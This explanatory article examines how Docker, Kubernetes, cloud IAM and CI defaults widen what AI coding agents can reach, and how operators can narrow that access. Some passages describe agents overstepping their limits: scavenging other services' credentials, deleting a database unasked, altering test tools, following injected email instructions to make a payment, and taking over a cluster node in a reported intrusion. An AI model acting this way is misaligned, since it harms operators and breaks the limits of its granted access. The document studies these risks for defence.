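# Permissive infrastructure defaults and what they let AI agents do

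## What is a default, and how does it add to what an agent can do?

A default is the setting that applies when nobody makes a choice. In computing infrastructure, defaults determine whether a program can open network connections, which identity it carries, and what that identity may read or change. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command shell, to work on a task over many steps. It usually runs on the same infrastructure as other software, so it starts with whatever access the defaults supply, including access that nobody chose for the task.

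Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test. The agent has to read the source code, edit a few files, run the test, read the error message and try again, and it may have to download a library. The job requires only some files, a way to run programs and perhaps one network address. Four systems determine what access the agent actually gets.

### The systems beneath the agent

A container runtime starts containers, which are processes that have their own view of files, network and users but share the host's operating-system kernel. Docker's widely used runtime builds each container from two kernel features. Namespaces keep the container's processes from seeing those of other containers or the host, and control groups cap its use of memory and processor time. Linux also splits the power of the root user, the administrator account, into separate privileges called Linux capabilities.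 Docker gives every container a standard set of these unless someone asks for a different one. An agent running in a container gets the same set by default, though a test run may need none of them.

Kubernetes runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Its smallest unit is the pod, which is one or more containers that share a network address and identity. That identity is a service account, an account for software rather than a person. If a pod's author doesn't name an account, the pod gets the one called "default" in its namespace (a named partition of the cluster), along with that account's credentials, according to *Service Accounts* in the official Kubernetes documentation. The account can do almost nothing at first. But every pod in the namespace without a named account shares it, so if a colleague grants it more permissions for some other program, an agent running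 in one of those pods gains them too.

Cloud platforms control who may do what through identity and access management (IAM). On Amazon Web Services (AWS), an administrator attaches a role to a virtual machine, and programs on the machine get temporary credentials for that role from the metadata service, an address reachable from inside the machine. One role can serve many machines, and AWS's *IAM roles for Amazon EC2* notes that a change to the role applies to all of them. If the agent's pod runs on such a machine and nothing blocks its access to that address, the agent can get credentials for the machine's role.

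Continuous integration (CI) is the set of automated jobs that build, test and release code when a repository changes. The code-hosting company GitHub gives each of its CI jobs a token for the repository. Until early 2023, that token could read and write by default. GitHub (2023) called this default "too permissive" when it moved new accounts to a read-only token. Under the older setting, an agent that runs in a CI job only to find out why a test fails can also change the repository.

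### Skill and access

An agent's capability is what it can bring about, which depends on access as well as skill. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing agents, defines capability as the actions a system can execute by itself "over the tools and resources it has access to". Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* distinguishes a system's absolute capabilities, which are all the behaviours it could exhibit, from its available affordances, which are the resources and opportunities that its environment offers for affecting the world. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), also from Apollo Research, further distinguishes permissions, which are the authorisations under which a system may use those affordances.

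In the test-repair example, a cloud command-line tool inside the container is an affordance, a role that allows deleting a database is a permission, and knowing how to delete a database is a skill. If two copies of the same model get the same instruction, one on a machine with that role and one on a machine without it, only the first can destroy the data, even though neither was retrained. Testing the model's safety on the machine without the role would also provide little information about its safety on the other machine.

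Stix and colleagues focus on the environment because they think researchers still understand too little about how a model's abilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control. This is a good practical reason to examine defaults, since an operator can look up a role's permissions, which isn't possible for a model's inclinations. Apollo Research recommends auditing any proposal to change an AI system's affordances. Those audits would miss access granted by default, because nobody proposes it.

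### What counts as a default

Engineers tend to call any over-broad setting a bad default. Five different things go by that name, and each has its own remedy.

| Source of the access | Who chose it | In the test-repair example | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped default | The vendor, for all customers | The container starts with the vendor's list of Linux capabilities | The vendor, in a new release; the operator, with an explicit setting |
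| Quick-start template | Whoever wrote the sample | The team copied a sample policy that opens every storage bucket | The sample's author, and then every team that copied it |
| Inherited setting | The organisation, perhaps years ago | The repository takes a read/write job token from its parent organisation | The organisation's administrator |
| Local mistake | Someone on the team | A colleague gave the service account administrator rights to get past an error | The team |
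| Software flaw | Nobody | A kernel bug lets a process leave its container | The vendor, with a patch |

An inherited setting is easy to mistake for a vendor's current default. In 2023, GitHub made the token read-only by default for new enterprises, new independent organisations and new personal repositories. It left existing customers' settings unchanged, and a new repository inside an organisation inherits that organisation's setting. A repository created today can therefore still give its CI jobs a write token, even though GitHub's own default has been read-only for years. Customers now have to fix this themselves. The author of a CI job can narrow the token for that job, and an organisation's owners can block write access across its repositories.

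Templates pose a different problem, because some of them keep changing after a customer adopts them. Cloud providers publish ready-made IAM policies, known as managed policies, for common tasks. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, find these better than blanket grants but often broader than an application requires. They also note that in December 2021 AWS inadvertently added permission to read stored objects to a managed policy intended only for metadata. This widened the policy for customers who had not changed any settings.

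*The Common Misuse Scoring System (CMSS)* (LeMay, Scarfone and Mell, 2012), a report for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes software flaws from security configuration issues and feature misuse. A software flaw is an unintended error in design or coding. A security configuration issue is the use of a setting that weakens security. Feature misuse involves a feature that works as its designer intended but relies on a trust assumption that an attacker can violate. Permissive defaults belong in the configuration or misuse category. The metadata service, for example, relies on the assumption that every program on the machine should have the machine's role.

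Patches do not help with any of this. LeMay and colleagues point out that a system may have no known flaws at a given moment, but it always has configuration issues and openings for misuse. They add that threats change during a feature's lifetime, so an assumption that was reasonable when the feature was designed may not stay reasonable.

### The older principles

Security researchers worked out most of the relevant theory decades before language models. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, two of which bear directly on defaults. They credit one of these, fail-safe defaults, to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. Under this principle, a system denies access unless specified conditions for granting it are met. Designers of a large system will inevitably give some objects too little thought, and those objects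 are safer if the system denies access by default.

Least privilege is the rule that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. It limits the damage from an accident and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine after a misuse.

A system can follow one of these principles and break the other. Docker drops every Linux capability that is not on its allowlist, as fail-safe defaults prescribe. But the list has to suit many applications, so it may well allow more than any single one needs, and Docker itself advises users to remove the capabilities their processes do not need. Saltzer and Schroeder thought their principles were most useful as warnings that a design needs another look, rather than as absolute rules.

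Ambient authority helps explain how a program comes to use a permission that nobody meant it to use. Miller, Yee and Shapiro's *Capability Myths Demolished* defines it as authority that its user exercises without selecting it. The paper's analogy is a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone entitled to pass. File permissions in Unix work this way. A program asks to open a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails depending on the account the program runs under. Cloud credentials often work similarly. On a machine with a role, AWS's command-line tools fetch the temporary credentials and use them without being told to. A cloud command that the test-repair agent runs in a shell may therefore succeed, even though nothing in the command shows whose authority it uses.

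The confused deputy is the classic accident that ambient authority makes possible. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the staff gave it permission to write any file there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. One user learned that file's name and gave it as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing file.

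Hardy asks which line of code was wrong and finds none. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it. It became wrong on the day the staff added the licence. From then on the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's request, and had no means of stating which it meant to use for a given file. Tymshare first patched the system with a call for switching between the two authorities, and soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's own remedy was a token that both identifies one file and authorises writing to it, so that a user could pass on only what that user already had. (Researchers call such tokens "capabilities" as well, a sense unrelated to Linux capabilities or to what an agent can bring about.)

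### Why excess access goes unnoticed

Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why permissive settings last so long. When a system wrongly refuses access, a legitimate user complains, so someone soon finds the mistake. But a failure that wrongly allows access "may go unnoticed in normal use", because normal use does not include trying to reach things that should be off limits.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta recently measured excess permissions in 789 open-source applications built from small cloud functions that AWS runs on demand. They compared the permissions in each application's policy with the calls its source code makes. On average, an application held 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. Only 47.7% of the applications had any excess permissions, so a minority with extremely broad policies raises the average. Many of those policies contain wildcards, single characters that grant all actions of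 one service or of every service.

In one ordinary case, a task-list application has five functions that share a single policy, which grants six permissions on one database table. Each function needs only one of them. The function that lists tasks can therefore also delete them, though it presumably never has. The application works, and no error message will reveal that each function has five permissions it doesn't need.

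AWS acknowledges that customers sometimes grant a new role more permissions than it needs. It offers a tool that reads the activity logs and drafts a policy from the permissions the role has used. The logs therefore contain evidence of excess permissions, but someone has to check for it.

### When the workload is an agent

All of this assumes that a program does what its source code specifies and that its surplus permissions go unused unless an intruder gets in. Yeboah-Duako and Datta therefore assume an attacker who must first compromise a function, for instance through a malicious dependency. A coding agent writes and runs new programs as part of its ordinary work, so it can use the permissions it holds much more easily, without anyone compromising it first.

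An agent also tries other approaches when something fails. If a test fails because it cannot connect to a database, a conventional test runner reports the error and stops. An agent may search the file system for connection details, find a credential that belongs to another service, and use it to try to get the test to pass. Normal use, with no attacker involved, now includes this kind of search for access, which Saltzer and Schroeder thought it left out. Some surplus permissions also lead to further ones. In Yeboah-Duako and Datta's study, 18.8% of the applications held permissions they did not need that allow privilege escalation, such as taking on another role. A more skilful model will find more of these routes, so the same default gives it more access.

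An agent may also act on instructions that don't come from its user. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, treats an agent with tools as a deputy in Hardy's sense that often holds broad, long-lived permissions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how agents differ from Hardy's compiler. An agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the text it reads. Authority passes along a chain of people, services and subordinate agents. The hostile request can arrive inside a document or an email, whereas Hardy's user had to type a file name. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the original task was read-only, and the payment service accepts the valid credential and pays.

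*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the confused deputy a formal definition. Let $R$ be the set of permitted pairs of subject and resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a user and

$$(user, target) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (agent, target) \in R.$$

An employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent with administrative access for everyone's salary, and the agent provides it. The definition fits Hardy's compiler well, but it misses a case that matters at least as much for defaults. If the developer in the running example is entitled to delete the test database, and the agent deletes it without being asked in order to get a clean run, then both pairs are in $R$ and no deputy was confused. A check on the user's rights would allow the deletion, and only a narrower grant to the agent would have stopped it.

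*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that an agent should work out helpful steps without inventing new authority, and that its permissions should follow the user's current goal and expire with it. The survey acknowledges that working out steps is hard to separate from inventing authority, since useful tasks often require the agent to interpret an ambiguous request. Least privilege depends on someone knowing in advance what the job requires. Yeboah-Duako and Datta could determine this for a cloud function from its source code, but an agent has no equivalent source code because it decides on its calls as it goes. Activity logs are also a weaker guide for agents, because if an agent used a stray credential last month, a policy drafted from that month's log will include it.

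## What can an agent do in a container started with default settings?

In a Docker container with default settings, the test-repair agent runs as root, holds 14 Linux capabilities and can make most of the kernel's system calls. It can also open connections to the internet and use as much memory as the host can provide. It can't read the host's files, use the host's devices or interfere with the host's other processes, unless someone has added an option that allows this or there is a flaw in the kernel or runtime.

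### How container isolation works

Each of a container's namespaces gives it a private version of something Linux programs normally share, such as the list of running processes or the network interfaces. Control groups can stop one container from using so much memory or processor time that the others run short, but Docker points out that they don't stop it from accessing another container's data.

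A separate kernel feature called seccomp filters system calls, the requests a program makes for things only the kernel can do, such as opening a file or sending data. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and seccomp returns an error for any that its list doesn't allow. Many hosts add AppArmor or SELinux, kernel security modules that check the operation itself, whichever system call started it.

Unlike virtual machines, containers share the host's kernel, and namespaces don't isolate every part of it. The kernel's keyring, which stores cryptographic keys, isn't separated by container, so Docker's filter blocks the system calls that use it. Containers also share the host's page cache, which holds file contents in memory. If a program exploits a bug in a part of the kernel it can still call, the namespaces may not contain the damage.

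### The defaults one by one

Programs in a container run as root unless the image's author or the operator names another user, according to Docker's *Running containers*. Running as root lets an agent install packages and prepare files without permission errors, but it also lets the agent change anything inside the container, including the test tools whose results it reports. Root in a container has less power than root on the host. But Docker doesn't map it to a different user ID on the host by default, so a process that escapes may have root access there. Operators can name an ordinary user for the container or turn on that mapping, which Docker calls user namespaces. Docker was still fixing file-ownership bugs in the mapping in July and October 2026, which may help explain why it is off by default.

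Root's powers inside the container depend on its Linux capabilities. By default, Docker grants 14 and withholds 27, including those for loading kernel modules, setting the system clock and tracing arbitrary processes.

| Linux capabilities kept | What they allow | When a coding agent needs them |
|---|---|---|
| CHOWN, DAC_OVERRIDE, FOWNER, FSETID | Changing file owners and bypassing file permission checks | Installing system packages |
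| SETUID, SETGID, SETPCAP, SETFCAP | Switching to other users and groups; changing the Linux capabilities of processes and files | Running installers or services that switch user |
| NET_BIND_SERVICE, NET_RAW | Listening on ports below 1024; building raw network packets | Rarely, since a test server can use a higher port |
| KILL, MKNOD, SYS_CHROOT, AUDIT_WRITE | Signalling other users' processes; creating special files; changing the root directory; writing to the kernel's audit log | Rarely |

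The list suits ordinary server software, which often starts as root and then switches to a less powerful user. A container that only runs tests probably needs none of it. Red Hat noted in an older post that the specification for runc, the program that starts containers for Docker, keeps only three: AUDIT_WRITE, KILL and NET_BIND_SERVICE. Datadog's *Kernel capabilities in Linux should only be granted when necessary* suggests removing all of them and restoring only those a program uses, though it warns that some networking utilities may fail without NET_RAW. According to Red Hat, a process can't recover a capability that the runtime dropped before starting it, even by running a program that normally acquires root's powers.

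The default system-call filter blocks around 44 calls, including those for mounting file systems and restarting the host. Many of these also require a Linux capability that the container lacks, so they would fail even without the filter. Docker blocks others because of past problems, including those for io_uring, a fast input and output interface with flaws that attackers could exploit to break out of containers. Docker describes the filter as "moderately protective" and designed it to work with a wide range of applications. Red Hat's *Linux Capabilities and Seccomp* acknowledges that a stricter list would break more of them.

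Operators can supply a narrower filter, though Docker recommends keeping the default. The more common danger is probably that someone turns the filter off to get past an error. A container can also lack a filter even if nobody turned it off. Docker relies on a lower-level runtime called containerd, which other systems use directly. In Google's copy of the containerd source code, the default filter is an option that the calling program applies. Kubernetes can fall back to running containers without a filter, so a container that has one on a developer's laptop may run without it in a cluster.

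The network default is much looser. According to Docker's *Networking overview*, a container has internet access whenever its host does, with no further configuration. Containers on the default network can also reach one another by address. These defaults suit software that downloads updates or uses a database in another container. They also let the test-repair agent fetch a library with one command and upload the source code to any server with another. The agent may also reach a colleague's database in a neighbouring container. However, a container's ports stay closed to other machines until someone publishes them.

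Docker's "none" network removes all of a container's network connections, and an internal network lets it connect to chosen containers without external access. Docker's *Bridge network driver* also lists a setting that turns off traffic between containers. None of these options can allow access to one package server while blocking the rest of the internet. An operator needs a proxy or a firewall for that, and the extra work helps explain why so many containers keep the open default.

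Docker sets no limit on memory or processor time either. The right limit depends on the application, and a container without one can use capacity that would otherwise sit idle. But if the host runs short of memory, the kernel kills processes to free some, and Docker's *Resource constraints* warns that killing the wrong one can bring down the whole system. An agent that spends all night retrying a test suite that leaks memory could cause this without ill intent. Memory and processor limits prevent it, and they are among the easiest restrictions to add, since a test run's normal use is simple to measure.

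Developers put secrets in environment variables out of habit, rather than because of a Docker setting. An environment variable is a named value that a program receives when it starts. Docker itself sets only four in a Linux container, including the home directory and the search path for programs. Developers add passwords and access keys because nearly every programming language can read environment variables without extra code.

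*Why you shouldn't use ENV variables for secret data*, a post from 2017, warns that a program passes its variables on to every program it starts, which violates the principle of least privilege. Applications also tend to print all their variables when they report an error. An agent makes both problems worse because nearly everything it does involves starting other programs, and the model reads their output. If a failing test prints its environment, the key reaches the model and usually the session's logs as well. Docker's Compose tool can instead give a secret only to the services that someone names. This helps only if the agent's own container isn't one of them, since the agent can read any secret its container receives.

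### Options that remove the isolation

Some of the best-known container risks aren't defaults. Someone has to turn them on, often by copying a tutorial.

Privileged mode, the broadest of them, gives the container every Linux capability and access to all the host's devices. According to Docker, it also relaxes AppArmor or SELinux, so that the container has nearly the same access to the host as a program running outside it. People often use it to run Docker inside a container, which an ordinary container can't do. The container still has namespaces, but a process inside it can reach the host's files by using the host's disks directly. Red Hat notes that if an ordinary user started the container without root privileges, privileged mode can't give it more power than that user has. If a program needs only one device or Linux capability, the operator can grant just that one.

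Access to the runtime's control socket has a similar effect. Programs use the socket to tell Docker's background service to start and stop containers. That service runs as root by default and will, on request, start a container with the host's entire file system attached. A container that can use the socket can therefore get full control of the host, even if its own settings are strict. containerd's threat model describes access to its own socket as "root-equivalent" and treats whatever an authorised client does there as intended behaviour. An agent running directly on a developer's laptop has the same access if the developer has joined the user group that can use Docker without a password. An agent that has to build images is safer with a separate build service or with Docker's rootless mode, in which the background service doesn't run as root.

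A mounted host folder is the one option on this list that a coding agent often needs, because the developer wants to keep its edits. Docker makes such a folder writable by default, and changes inside the container appear on the host at once. If the folder is the project, the agent can edit the code as intended, but it can also edit a build script that the developer later runs outside the container with the developer's own permissions. If the folder is the developer's home directory, the agent may also get access keys for other systems. Developers can address these risks by mounting only the project, making any other mounts read-only, and reviewing changes before running them. Read-only mounts aren't perfect, though. In November 2026, Docker fixed a flaw that let a process make one writable while an operator was copying files into the container.

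Tutorials also recommend sharing the host's network or process list to fix connection or debugging problems. The containerd project advises against this unless a workload absolutely requires it, because sharing the host's namespaces bypasses the container's isolation by design.

### Are default containers unsafe for agents?

Docker considers its containers "quite secure" by default, especially if their processes don't run as root. This is reasonable for software that the operator chose and trusts. A web server makes a fairly predictable set of system calls and has no reason to search for credentials or build raw packets, so its extra permissions matter mainly if an intruder gets in. Stricter defaults would break programs for many people who face no intruder.

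A default container also protects the host from many of an agent's ordinary mistakes. If the test-repair agent deletes every file it can find, the developer loses only the container and any folders mounted in it. This is much safer than running the agent directly on a laptop.

A container's isolation is meant to protect the host and does little to protect anything the container can reach over the network. If the agent's environment contains a database password, the agent can delete the database even when every namespace and filter works as intended. This requires no kernel flaw or unusual skill, so I expect it to be more common than an escape to the host.

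 The kernel is the less likely route, but a failure there costs more.

In April 2026, researchers disclosed a Linux flaw they named Copy Fail. It affected kernels going back to 2017, and Docker (2026) described the exploit as trivial. The flaw was in the part of the kernel that offers cryptographic functions to programs. An unprivileged program could exploit the flaw to alter the page cache, changing what every process on the host read from a given file. Because containers share the page cache, a program in one container could affect the host and its other containers.

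Copy Fail was a flaw in Linux, but Docker's default filter allowed containers to reach it. It worked for ordinary users and required no Linux capability, so the usual advice to run containers as a non-root user with every capability removed would not have helped. The remedies were to patch the kernel or add a rule that blocked the cryptographic interface.

Docker's attempts to add that rule show why defaults are hard to tighten. Version 29.4.2, released two days after the disclosure, blocked the interface and an older system call that could also reach it. This cut off networking for many 32-bit programs. Five days later, version 29.4.3 restored the older call and moved the block into AppArmor and SELinux, which can block one kind of connection and allow the rest. Docker says this version alone removes the exposure, but acknowledges that the older call can still reach the interface on hosts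 without either module. Its SELinux protection also depends on a Docker setting that is off by default. On those hosts, only the kernel patch removes the exposure, and Ubuntu had not released one as of May 27.

Other flaws besides Copy Fail have let containers escape. In November 2025, Docker released fixes for three serious flaws in runc, each of which allowed a full breakout. In May 2026 it fixed another, which let a malicious container run its own program as root on the host when an operator copied files to or from the container. The container boundary is real, since containerd's maintainers treat escapes by unprivileged containers as bugs, but it holds only while the kernel and runtime have no reachable flaw that the operator hasn't patched.

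When a container runs trusted software, an attacker has to get code running inside it before any of these flaws is useful. A coding agent routinely runs new code, and it may run some of that code because of instructions hidden in a file or web page. The agent would still need to know of a working exploit and have some reason to use it. A later section covers experiments on how often models take such opportunities. On a patched machine that holds nothing else of value, a default container with restricted network access and no secrets may well be enough. On a host that also runs other people's workloads, one unpatched kernel flaw exposes all of them, which is the main argument for stronger isolation such as gVisor, Kata Containers or micro virtual machines.

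## What access does Kubernetes give a workload by default?

Suppose the developer moves the test-repair agent from a laptop to the company's Kubernetes cluster and writes a minimal pod description, with only a name and a container image. The agent gets a credential for the cluster's control interface, can connect to every other pod over the network and, in most configurations, runs without a system-call filter. The credential has almost no permissions by default, but administrators and installed software may have added more.

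People and programs read and change everything in the cluster through the API server, which is the control interface. The cluster's machines are called nodes, and a program called the kubelet runs the pods on each node. The table lists the defaults documented for Kubernetes 1.36. The current version is 1.37, and 1.38 is planned for December 16, 2026.

| What the pod gets | Setting | Value if nobody chooses | Last change |
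|---|---|---|---|
| A token for the API server | `automountServiceAccountToken` | On | 1.22: expiring tokens replaced long-lived ones |
| An open network | NetworkPolicy | No policy, so all traffic can pass | Still open in 1.36 |
| No limit on the privileges its author can request | Pod Security `enforce` level | `privileged` | 1.23: the check became active by default; 1.25: it became stable |
| No system-call filter | `seccompDefault`, on each node | Off | 1.27: the option became stable but stayed off |

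### A token in every pod

The kubelet puts the token in a file inside the container, where any program can read it. According to Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods*, an administrator can turn this off for a service account or a single pod, and the pod's setting takes precedence if the two differ. Microsoft's *Disable service account auto mount* recommends turning it off for any application that doesn't need the API server. A test run doesn't need the API server, so the test-repair agent could work without the token.

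Before version 1.22, Kubernetes automatically created long-term credentials for service accounts. Tokens now expire, and they stop working about a minute after the pod is deleted. This helps if someone finds a leaked token in an old log, but it does little to restrain an agent inside the pod, because the kubelet keeps replacing the token while the pod runs.

### An open network and a missing filter

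A Kubernetes namespace separates names and permissions, but it doesn't restrict network traffic. If a namespace has no network policy, its pods can open connections to pods in any other namespace and to the outside world. The test-repair agent can therefore try to connect to the payroll team's database, although the database may still require a password.

An administrator can restrict network traffic with a NetworkPolicy, which lists the connections that selected pods may make or receive. Once a policy covers a pod's outgoing traffic, that pod can make only the listed outgoing connections. The Kubernetes documentation page *Network Policies* includes a short policy that selects every pod in a namespace and allows no connections.

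A NetworkPolicy has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin enforces it. The API server accepts the policy either way, so it's worth testing that a forbidden connection fails. Blocking all outgoing traffic also blocks name lookups, so most applications stop working until someone adds an exception for the cluster's DNS service. The NetworkPolicy interface has no cluster-wide default, so a new namespace allows all traffic until someone adds a policy to it.

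A pod can also exchange traffic with its own node whatever the network policy, and most network plugins ignore policies for pods that share the node's network. Policy rules use IP addresses rather than hostnames, which makes it hard to write a rule for a package server whose addresses change. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a proposed security design for agents on Kubernetes, therefore recommends plugins that can filter by hostname.

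The missing system-call filter is easier to fix. The pod's author can request the container runtime's default filter, or an administrator can turn on `seccompDefault` for the node. Kubernetes' *Enable seccomp for all workloads with a new v1.22 alpha feature* (2021) recommends testing applications before turning the option on node by node, since a few programs need the calls that the filter blocks. A pod without the runtime's filter also doesn't get fixes made by updating that filter, which is how Docker first responded to Copy Fail.

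### How a weak token becomes a strong one

Role-based access control (RBAC) determines what a token can do. A role lists actions on kinds of objects, such as reading pods, and a binding gives that role to an account or a group, either in one namespace or across the cluster. Outside `kube-system`, the namespace for the cluster's own components, service accounts can do little more by default than see which kinds of objects the API server offers.

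RBAC permissions only add up, with no deny rules, so an account's access is the sum of every binding that nobody has removed. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* ranks the ways of granting a role from safest to least safe: to an account made for one application, to the namespace's "default" account, to all accounts in the namespace, and to all accounts in the cluster. People choose the riskier options because broad grants are easier to administer. Clusters that began on old versions of Kubernetes often inherited policies that gave every service account full access to the API server.

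Several permissions also allow much more than their names suggest. The table draws mainly on Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*.

| Permission | What it allows in practice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| List or watch Secrets (stored passwords and keys) | Reading the contents of all of them | Allow reading only the Secrets the task needs, by name |
| Create pods | Using any Secret in the namespace and acting as any of its service accounts | Give agents a namespace of their own |
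| Create service-account tokens | Acting as those accounts | Don't grant it to agents |
| Create persistent volumes | Reaching files on the nodes | Let administrators create volumes and let applications claim them |
| Read `nodes/proxy` | Running commands in any container on the node | Use the narrower node permissions that became stable in 1.36 |
| Change a namespace's labels | Loosening its Pod Security level | Reserve it for administrators |
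| Any wildcard | The same actions on kinds of objects that don't exist yet | List the objects |

The built-in "edit" role lets an agent update applications but not change roles. It also lets the agent read Secrets and run pods as any service account in the namespace, so the agent effectively has the permissions of all those accounts. The "view" role leaves out Secrets for this reason.

Some of the broadest roles in a cluster come with add-ons, which administrators install for storage, monitoring or logging, usually from a vendor's template. Many add-ons run as the default account in `kube-system`. A storage driver needs permissions across the cluster because it has to create volumes for applications in every namespace. According to *Kubernetes 1.36 quietly buried one of the worst RBAC patterns in production*, monitoring tools needed `nodes/proxy` to read a node's metrics because no narrower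 permission existed. Version 1.36 provides one, but an installed add-on keeps its old role until someone updates it.

Installing an add-on doesn't by itself let the test-repair agent use the add-on's role. The agent could use it if its own account can create pods or tokens in the add-on's namespace. It could also escape from its container and take the add-on's token from the node, which holds the tokens of all the pods running there. Some add-ons run on every node. Kubernetes advises operators to run powerful pods on as few nodes as possible and to keep them away from untrusted pods. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* recounts how an agent in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 took control of a node by using a storage driver's permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster.

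### What an admission policy adds

RBAC checks who is making a request, what action they want to take and on what kind of object, but not the object's contents. RBAC therefore lets an account that may create pods create either an ordinary test pod or a privileged one with the node's whole disk attached.

An admission policy checks the contents after RBAC has allowed the request and before the API server stores the object. Kubernetes has a built-in one for pods, called Pod Security admission, with three levels that Kubernetes' *Security* defines:

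- **Privileged** has no restrictions. It is the default, according to Kubernetes' *Enforce Pod Security Standards by Configuring the Built-in Admission Controller*, so the check runs on every new pod and rejects none of them.
- **Baseline** forbids privileged mode, host folders and sharing the host's network or process list. It also stops authors from adding Linux capabilities beyond a list of 13, which is Docker's default set without NET_RAW.
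- **Restricted** also requires an ordinary user instead of root, blocks programs from gaining privileges, and allows only certain kinds of volume.

Baseline still accepts a pod that runs as root with no system-call filter. It only forbids explicitly turning the filter off, whereas Restricted requires the pod's author to specify one. Restricted is the better starting point for an agent that runs code it has just written, and Podala Narasimha recommends it for every namespace that contains agents or their sandboxes.

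Administrators can set a level for a single namespace by labelling it, or for the whole cluster. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* describes two trial modes, which warn users or write to the audit log without rejecting anything. The check applies when someone creates a pod, so a new label doesn't stop pods that are already running, though Kubernetes warns the administrator about any that violate the new level.

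The lack of an enforced level matters more than any single permission because it makes many other permissions dangerous. To prevent privileged pods through RBAC alone, an administrator would have to find every account that can create pods, either directly or by creating a job or deployment, and repeat the search whenever someone installed an add-on. Missing one account could give an agent root access to a node. An enforced Baseline level rejects privileged pods no matter which account requests them.

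This protection has gaps, though. Admission policies don't check reads, so they don't stop an account with permission to list Secrets from doing so. Even under Restricted, a new pod can use the namespace's Secrets and run as any of its service accounts. ARMO's *C-0278* points out that Pod Security admission doesn't cover persistent volumes, which can also expose a node's files. Access through `nodes/proxy` bypasses both admission policies and the audit log.

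Administrators often leave `kube-system` at the privileged level because some of the cluster's own components need access to the host. An account that can create pods in every namespace can create a privileged pod there. Setting a level for each namespace would therefore not have been enough to contain a storage driver with cluster-wide rights. The administrator also needs to narrow the driver's role or add a rule limiting who may create privileged pods.

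Kubernetes supports such rules through its ValidatingAdmissionPolicy feature. Podala Narasimha gives an example that applies only to the agents' service accounts. The agents may change how many copies of an application run, but they can't reduce the number to zero, delete the application or touch the cluster's own namespaces. RBAC can't express the limit on scaling, since it either allows scaling or doesn't. Because the API server enforces the rule, the rule applies even if an agent bypasses its usual tools and contacts the server directly.

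However, the example identifies agents by account name. If an agent obtains a storage driver's token, the API server attributes the agent's requests to the driver, and the rule doesn't apply. Podala Narasimha's design partly addresses this by keeping tokens out of agents' sandboxes, but the paper reports no measurements of how well the whole arrangement works.

Administrators have also gained a better way to change defaults. Kubernetes 1.36 made MutatingAdmissionPolicy stable, according to Last Week In Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending April 19, 2026* (2026). The policy can edit a request instead of rejecting it, so an administrator could use it to fill in a safer value where a pod's author left one out.

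### What the managed services leave to the customer

Many organisations rent Kubernetes as a service from Amazon (EKS), Microsoft (AKS) or Google (GKE), which run the API server for them. Customers should check whether the provider has closed the open defaults. Google Cloud's *Apply predefined Pod-level security policies using PodSecurity*, for instance, describes the Pod Security levels as policies the customer can apply.

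Audit logging is the default that matters most after something goes wrong. EKS can produce five kinds of control-plane log (API server, audit, authentication, controller manager and scheduler), but all are off until the customer enables them, and the customer pays to collect and store them. The audit log records who did what to which object. Without it, a team may not be able to tell whether an agent read a Secret or requested another account's token.

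Podala Narasimha says these records go to Azure Monitor on AKS and to Google's Cloud Audit Logs on GKE. A team using either platform should confirm that reads of Secrets and requests for tokens appear there before it starts an agent.

Turning on the log isn't enough either. Kubelets request new tokens all day, so people would soon ignore an alert on every request. trackr.live suggests looking for a node that requests a token for an account that no pod on that node uses. The log also can't show an agent reading a token already in a file, because reading a file sends no request to the API server.

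The providers differ more clearly in the extra protection they offer, as Podala Narasimha's comparison from late 2026 shows.

| Protection | EKS | AKS | GKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering outgoing traffic by hostname | Needs a separate plugin or proxy | Paid add-on | Available with Google's newer network system |
| Stronger isolation than a standard container | Customer installs and patches it | Managed, using small virtual machines | Managed, using gVisor |
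| Short-lived cloud credentials for each service account | Available | Available | Available |

Confining an agent that runs untrusted code therefore takes more work on EKS. On all three services, the customer still has to choose these protections for the agent's pods.

Since Kubernetes 1.28, EKS has by default encrypted all Kubernetes API data, including Secrets, with an additional layer of keys. This protects the data if someone steals the storage. But the API server decrypts a Secret for any account that RBAC allows to read it, so the encryption doesn't stop an agent with an over-broad role from reading Secrets.

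### Why the defaults stay open

Kubernetes' maintainers leave the system-call filter off by default mainly for compatibility. When the option to turn on a default filter became stable, a contributor asked whether Kubernetes would ever enable it by default. In the discussion on Kubernetes' *Kubelet option to enable seccomp by default*, the feature's developer answered that this "could implicitly break existing workloads on upgrades". But the project had acknowledged in 2021 that running without a filter was something to fix in the long term.

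Permissive defaults also make Kubernetes easier to start using. If the network blocked traffic by default, a newcomer's first application couldn't look up a hostname until they had written a policy to allow it. Narrow roles take more effort to maintain than broad ones, and the Restricted policy gives up some compatibility for stronger protection. When Pod Security admission reached beta, Kubernetes (2021) said it hoped administrators would use it "to enforce secure defaults", which leaves the decision to each cluster's administrators.

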